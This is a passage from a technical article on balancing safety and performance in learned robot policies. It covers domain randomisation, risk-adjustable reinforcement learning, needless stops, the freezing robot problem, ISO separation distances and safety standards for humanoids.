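| Method | Training reward | Training cost | Test reward | Test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated world | 93.0 | 9.7 | 91.4 | 29.6 |
| Domain randomisation | 61.2 | 9.6 | 83.2 | 35.9 |
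| SPiDR | 35.5 | 10.0 | 43.4 | 11.2 |
| Adversarial training | 30.2 | 9.8 | 12.9 | 24.1 |
| Adjustable risk level | 35.2 | 9.5 | 49.6 | 8.9 |

In the test worlds, only training in one world and the adjustable method the paper introduces are on the frontier. Training in one world earned more reward than domain randomisation at a lower cost. The adjustable method did better than SPiDR and adversarial training on both measures. Adversarial training gave up the most reward, and its cost was still more than twice the budget.

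Where engineers count unsafe events can change which policy looks best. In the training columns, all five policies caused nearly the same number of unsafe events, so a comparison at equal safety would have favoured the policy that trained in one world. That policy caused three times as many unsafe events in the test worlds.

SPiDR and the adjustable method had different costs in the test worlds, so their rewards aren't directly comparable. A robot could match SPiDR's average cost of 11.2 by choosing a policy at random before each run, with an 11% chance of the single-world policy and an 89% chance of the adjustable one. Its average reward would be about 54, compared with SPiDR's 43. That gap isn't much larger than the variation reported for the adjustable policy's reward (±8.5). The mixture is also useful only for comparison, because about one run in nine would use a policy with three times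 the permitted cost.

Riskier policies don't always earn more reward. In the paper's second task, a simulated car followed a human driver. The policy trained in one world had a 44% higher cost and earned 30% less reward than the one trained with domain randomisation, although rewards varied widely. SPiDR's real race car also earned more reward when it drove more carefully.

### Counting needless stops

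A robot that never moves would score best if engineers counted only accidents. In the navigation tests above, the SPiDR policy sometimes stopped the simulated robot completely, which reduced both its cost and its reward.

When danger is rare, most stops are likely to be needless. Suppose a delivery robot has 10,000 encounters with people and objects in a month, and ten of them would end in a collision if it kept going. If its shield stops it in all ten, and also in 2% of the harmless encounters, it stops about 210 times, and about 95% of those stops are needless. A better sensor might halve the false alarms without allowing any collisions, whereas a looser shield threshold may reduce stops but allow more collisions.

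Engineers can check whether a stop was needed by saving the robot's state when it stops and continuing from there in simulation with the shield switched off. If the simulated robot gets past without harm, the stop was probably unnecessary. But simulators are least reliable at modeling people and contact, where errors do the most damage, so the result justifies a closer look at the stop but doesn't by itself justify loosening the shield.

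Engineers need to record the time lost and the tasks abandoned as well as the number of stops, because some stops reduce performance more than others. A two-second pause in an empty corridor matters much less than blocking a doorway for a minute.

### How much variation to train with

The range of domain randomisation is one of the main settings that control how cautious a policy is. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three ranges for TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall and weighing about 100 kg.

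| | Narrow | Intermediate | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and body mass (1 = normal) | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0–5 ms | 0–10 ms | 0–15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The intermediate result matches the one from the study's test in a second simulator at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, so these errors appear to measure transfer from one simulator to another, not to the real robot. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed with the range.

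In this case, the error in speed was 32% above the best result when the range was too wide and 72% above it when the range was too narrow. Cha and colleagues attribute the loss from excessively wide ranges to conservative behaviour. However, the error doesn't measure safety, because a robot that walks too slowly can have the same error as one that keeps stumbling, and the comparison doesn't include falls.

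In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) raced a small remote-controlled car on a 17 m track. They measured its speed and, as a form of safety, how far and for how long it went over the edge. In training, they multiplied the friction by a random factor with a standard deviation of 0%, 2%, 5% or 10%, and evaluated each setting over 20 laps.

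As friction varied more in training, laps tended to get slower and the car strayed less, so the policy moved along the frontier. When Czechmanowski and colleagues also varied the car's other properties, such as its mass and weight distribution, the policy moved off the frontier, because laps were slower and the car strayed further than with friction variation alone.

They chose the policy with 2% variation in friction for their main comparison on the real car, which again lasted 20 laps:

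| Driver | Average lap | Off-track measure per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 5.77 s | 0.0022 m·s |
| Learned policy, trained without motor lag | 6.79 s | 0.0012 m·s |
| Conventional controller | 5.80 s | 0.0008 m·s |
| Expert human driver | 5.94 s | 0.0197 m·s |

The off-track measure multiplies distance by time, so a car that is 2 cm over the edge for a tenth of a second scores 0.002.

Czechmanowski and colleagues' policy set the fastest lap, at 5.56 seconds compared with 5.64 for the conventional controller. But it was only 0.04 seconds faster on average, which could be chance, and its off-track measure was 2.6 times as high. The researchers conclude that their policy outperformed both the controller and the human driver, but neither the policy nor the controller was better on both average speed and staying on the track. The human driver was slower than both and left the track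 more, possibly because the surface was more slippery than those used in competitions.

The largest slowdown in the table came from an inaccurate simulator. When the simulator left out the lag in the steering and drive motors, each lap took about a second longer, an increase of 18%. This is one reason to correct a simulator with real data before making the policy more cautious.

### Why both extremes hurt

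A policy can rely on details that are true only in the simulator if its training includes too little variation. Too much variation forces it to choose actions that work under very different conditions. The racing policy had no memory of its earlier actions, so it couldn't infer which kind of car it was driving and adapt.

Caution can reduce performance much more when many properties vary at once. Suppose a robot has ten uncertain properties, each of which, at its worst, reduces the robot's safe driving speed by 5%. A policy that allows for the worst value of one property drives 5% slower, but a policy that allows for the worst values of all ten at once drives about 40% slower, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. If the properties are independent and each has a one in ten chance of being near its worst, the chance that all ten are near their worst at once is one in ten billion.

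Some combinations of simulated properties may be impossible. A heavier load in a robot's gripper also moves the robot's centre of mass, so a simulator that varies load and centre of mass separately trains the policy for robots that can't exist. Lee (2026), in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends measuring the important properties first, then varying only what remains uncertain, with realistic links between the properties. Lee also recommends testing the policy both in the most likely conditions and in conditions left out of training.

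Engineers may also be able to improve the trade-off between caution and performance by changing what they vary in simulation. Cha and colleagues disturbed the robot's joint torques instead of randomising the usual physical settings. At the start of each run, they drew random weights for a small neural network that took in the robot's current state and produced disturbances of up to 50 newton-metres at the joints. Disturbances that depend on the robot's movement can imitate errors for which the simulator has no setting, such as springy joints. Half of the simulated robots had no disturbance, so the policy also practised normal walking.

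In the second simulator, this policy had a forward-speed error of 0.134 m/s in normal conditions, compared with 0.201 m/s for ordinary domain randomisation. On the real robot, both methods followed commands about equally well on the laboratory floor. When the robot walked on a soft gym mat with modified feet and extra batteries, it fell with every policy trained with domain randomisation but kept walking with all three trained with the new method. The extra robustness came with little or no loss of performance in normal walking, but the test covered only one robot and three versions of the policy.

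### Changing the risk level after training

A fixed level of caution is unlikely to suit every place a robot works, but engineers can make the level adjustable with *distributional reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the average reward or cost that will follow from a situation. The distributional kind estimates the probability of each possible outcome, so the robot can give more weight to the bad ones. A number called the *risk level* sets how much more.

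For example, suppose climbing a step has five equally likely outcomes, with rewards of 0, 8, 9, 10 and 11, where 0 is a fall. Refusing to climb always earns 5. Climbing earns 7.6 on average, so a policy that ignores risk will climb. The Wang transform, one of the weightings described earlier, can put half the weight on the fall. The weighted average for climbing is then only about 4.5, so a cautious policy will refuse.

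Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with the risk level as an input. They varied that input during training so that the policy learned the whole range. An operator could then change the robot's caution while it was walking.

They commanded the real robot to walk up two steps at 1.2 m/s. These counts follow from the percentages in their results:

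| Step | Risk level | Refused | Tried and failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 cm | Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm | Cautious | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Caution didn't reduce the number of successes on the higher step, because the robot never climbed it at any risk level. By refusing to try, the cautious robot avoided six failed attempts. On the lower step, the cautious setting had three fewer successes than the risk-seeking one and one more failure, so it looks over-cautious there, but with eight tries per setting, the difference could easily be chance. The table records failed climbs, not falls or damage, so it shows that the risk level changed the real robot's behaviour but not that it prevented injuries.

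The three settings would have looked identical on the higher step if Schneider and colleagues had recorded only successes, so it is useful to record refusals separately.

Schneider and colleagues also tried adjusting caution by changing how much they rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed. At the most cautious setting they gave no reward for this, and in simulation the robot learned to stop walking.

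### Choosing the risk level automatically

Since then, researchers have tried to remove the need for an operator to choose the risk level. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained several policies at different risk levels. Each policy maximised its average reward while keeping the average reward in its worst runs above a limit. The share of runs that counted as the worst determined how cautious the policy was.

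A selection algorithm called a *bandit* then tries each policy once on the robot. After that, it repeatedly picks the policy with the highest average reward so far plus an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the policy gets more trials. Zeng and Dixit tested the method in simulation and on a four-legged Unitree Go2. They report that it found the best policy for unfamiliar terrain within two minutes.

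The drawback is that the bandit has to try the riskiest policy to find out how well it works. It also chooses by reward and doesn't count unsafe events separately, so it may settle on a policy that earns slightly more reward but makes the robot fall more often. That may be acceptable for a small robot on open ground, but not for one working among people.

The adjustable method in the navigation table starts out cautious and becomes less so as the robot learns about its surroundings. It measures risk with CVaR, so at a risk level of 0.6 it averages the worst 40% of its predicted outcomes, and at 0 it averages all of them.

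According to the theory behind the method, caution must reduce the expected cost by at least L × ε, the amount by which the cost could exceed its limit under the bound described earlier. More data reduces ε, the error in the robot's estimate of its surroundings, so a smaller reduction in cost is enough and the robot can take more risk.

In the simulated navigation task, the method stayed within budget from the start. With no extra initial caution, the cost exceeded the budget at first and fell only as the robot collected data. Engineers can therefore give up more performance for caution in the early runs and less later, without retraining the policy.

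But the method uses simulation to work out how much caution each amount of data requires, so an inaccurate simulator can make the robot less cautious too soon. It also assumes that the surroundings don't change. A robot that has become less cautious on dry pavement can't detect sudden ice, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

### The freezing robot problem

Too much caution can stop a robot from working at all. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem* in an abstract that fish60 (2010) posted online in *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010 (fish60)*. In a complicated enough crowd, a robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman's (2013) doctoral thesis on navigation in dense crowds starts from this problem.

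A robot in a corridor 3 m wide might meet a person walking in the middle at 1.3 m/s. If the planner avoids every place the person *could* reach, the forbidden area grows by 1.3 m in every direction each second. After about 1.2 seconds it reaches both walls, and any plan to pass the person looks unsafe. Standing still doesn't satisfy the rule for long either, because the person could walk into the robot.

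Trautman and Krause argued that neither the predictions of individual people's paths nor the uncertainty in those predictions was the main cause of the problem. Even a perfect forecast of where people would walk without the robot can leave no room for it. If two people are walking with a 50 cm gap between them and the robot needs 80 cm, the planner finds no way through, although in reality each person might move 15 cm aside to let the robot pass.

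Their solution was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. In simplified form:

probability of a set of paths ∝ K × P(robot's path) × P(first person's path) × P(second person's path) × …

K is close to 0 if any two paths come too near each other and close to 1 otherwise, so combinations in which people and robots avoid each other become more likely.

Suppose a person walks straight ahead 90% of the time and steps aside 10% of the time. A planner that ignores interaction predicts a 90% chance of a collision if the robot goes ahead. Now let K be 0.01 for a collision and 1 otherwise. If the robot goes ahead, the weight for walking straight is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the weight for stepping aside is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The predicted chance that the person steps aside is then 0.1/0.109, or about 92%.

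The robot can now move, but the 92% comes mainly from the choice of K. Nobody has observed whether this person has noticed the robot. Someone who is looking at a phone or can't see well may still walk straight ahead. A policy trained with simulated people who always make way can learn to drive straight at them, as described earlier.

One compromise is for the robot to move forward slowly, giving the person a chance to make way, and to stop if they don't. At 0.3 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², it stops within about 11 cm. The robot still loses time this way, and someone could still walk into it or trip over it.

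### Working speed near people

For a robot arm in a factory, engineers can calculate how much space a given speed requires. The *protective separation distance* is the smallest distance between a person and a moving robot that still lets the robot stop before they touch. The calculation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates that specification. For a robot moving at a steady speed, the distance is:

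S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, usually taken as 1.6 m/s if the system doesn't measure it.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- B is the robot's braking distance.
- C allows for how far a person can reach into the area before the sensors detect them.
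- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The table shows this calculation for one arm at two speeds, assuming a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 5 m/s², and a total of 0.3 m for C and Z.

| | Fast, 2 m/s | Slow, 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.80 m | 0.24 m |
| Arm's movement before braking | 0.20 m | 0.03 m |
| Arm's movement while braking | 0.40 m | 0.01 m |
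| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation distance | 1.70 m | 0.57 m |

The slow arm moves at an eighth of the speed but still needs a third of the separation distance, because the allowances stay the same and the person keeps walking while the system reacts. Faster sensors shorten the distance without slowing the arm. Halving the reaction time cuts the fast arm's separation distance by 18 cm.

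The cost in production depends heavily on when the speed limit applies. Suppose that the arm moves 4 m to handle each part and spends another 3 seconds gripping and releasing it. For 20% of the shift, a person stands 1.2 m away, and for the rest nobody is near. At that distance, the formula allows about 1.34 m/s. Ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down, the arm's output would be:

| Speed rule | Cycle time with nobody near | Cycle time with a person at 1.2 m | Parts an hour |
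|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.25 m/s | 19 s | 19 s | 189 |
| 2 m/s, but stop within 1.7 m of a person | 5 s | stopped | 576 |
| 2 m/s, but 0.25 m/s within 1.7 m of a person | 5 s | 19 s | 614 |
| Speed adjusted to the person's distance | 5 s | 6 s | 696 |

With no one nearby, the arm would handle 720 parts an hour. All four rules in this example meet the same separation requirement, but the fixed limit reduces that output by 74% and the adaptive limit by only 3%, so most of the loss under the fixed limit is unnecessary for meeting the requirement.

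However, the adaptive rule depends more on the distance sensor. If a person is 0.7 m away and the sensor reports 1.2 m, the arm moves much too fast, and the allowances in this example don't cover an error that large. The fixed limit would still leave enough distance.

A learned policy could reduce the delay further by choosing where the arm moves. For example, a detour might lengthen the arm's path from 4 m to 5 m but keep it at least 1.7 m from the person. The arm could then move at full speed and finish in 2.5 seconds, compared with 3 seconds on the shorter route, where it has to slow down. The policy can learn to take such detours only if its simulator includes the speed rule. A policy trained only at full speed may also mistime its movements when the safety system slows the arm.

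### Humanoids that can't simply stop

These calculations assume that a robot is safe once it stops. But a humanoid needs power to stay upright, and some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). In a July 2026 report in Mint, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

Manufacturers deal with this in different ways, each with its own drawback. Agility's humanoids work inside a plastic enclosure at a car-parts factory, which protects people but keeps them out of the robots' workspace. Dexmate puts its robots on heavy wheeled bases, which are stable but can't climb stairs. Neura Robotics says its 176-pound humanoid first tries to regain its balance after a fault, and collapses onto itself if it can't.

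Existing standards don't fully cover balancing robots that move around industrial sites. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 13482 doesn't cover robots in industrial settings.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. It had reached consultation on a committee draft by June 2026. The expert panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028, according to Mint. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project, begun in January 2026, for a European version.

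The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover household robots or robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A planned second part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

Slowing down protects people less from a humanoid than from a robot arm. If a 1.7 m robot takes a second to fall, a person walking towards it covers 1.6 m in that time, so they would have to start at least 3.3 m away to stay clear. A robot standing still needs almost as much room, because it can fall too.
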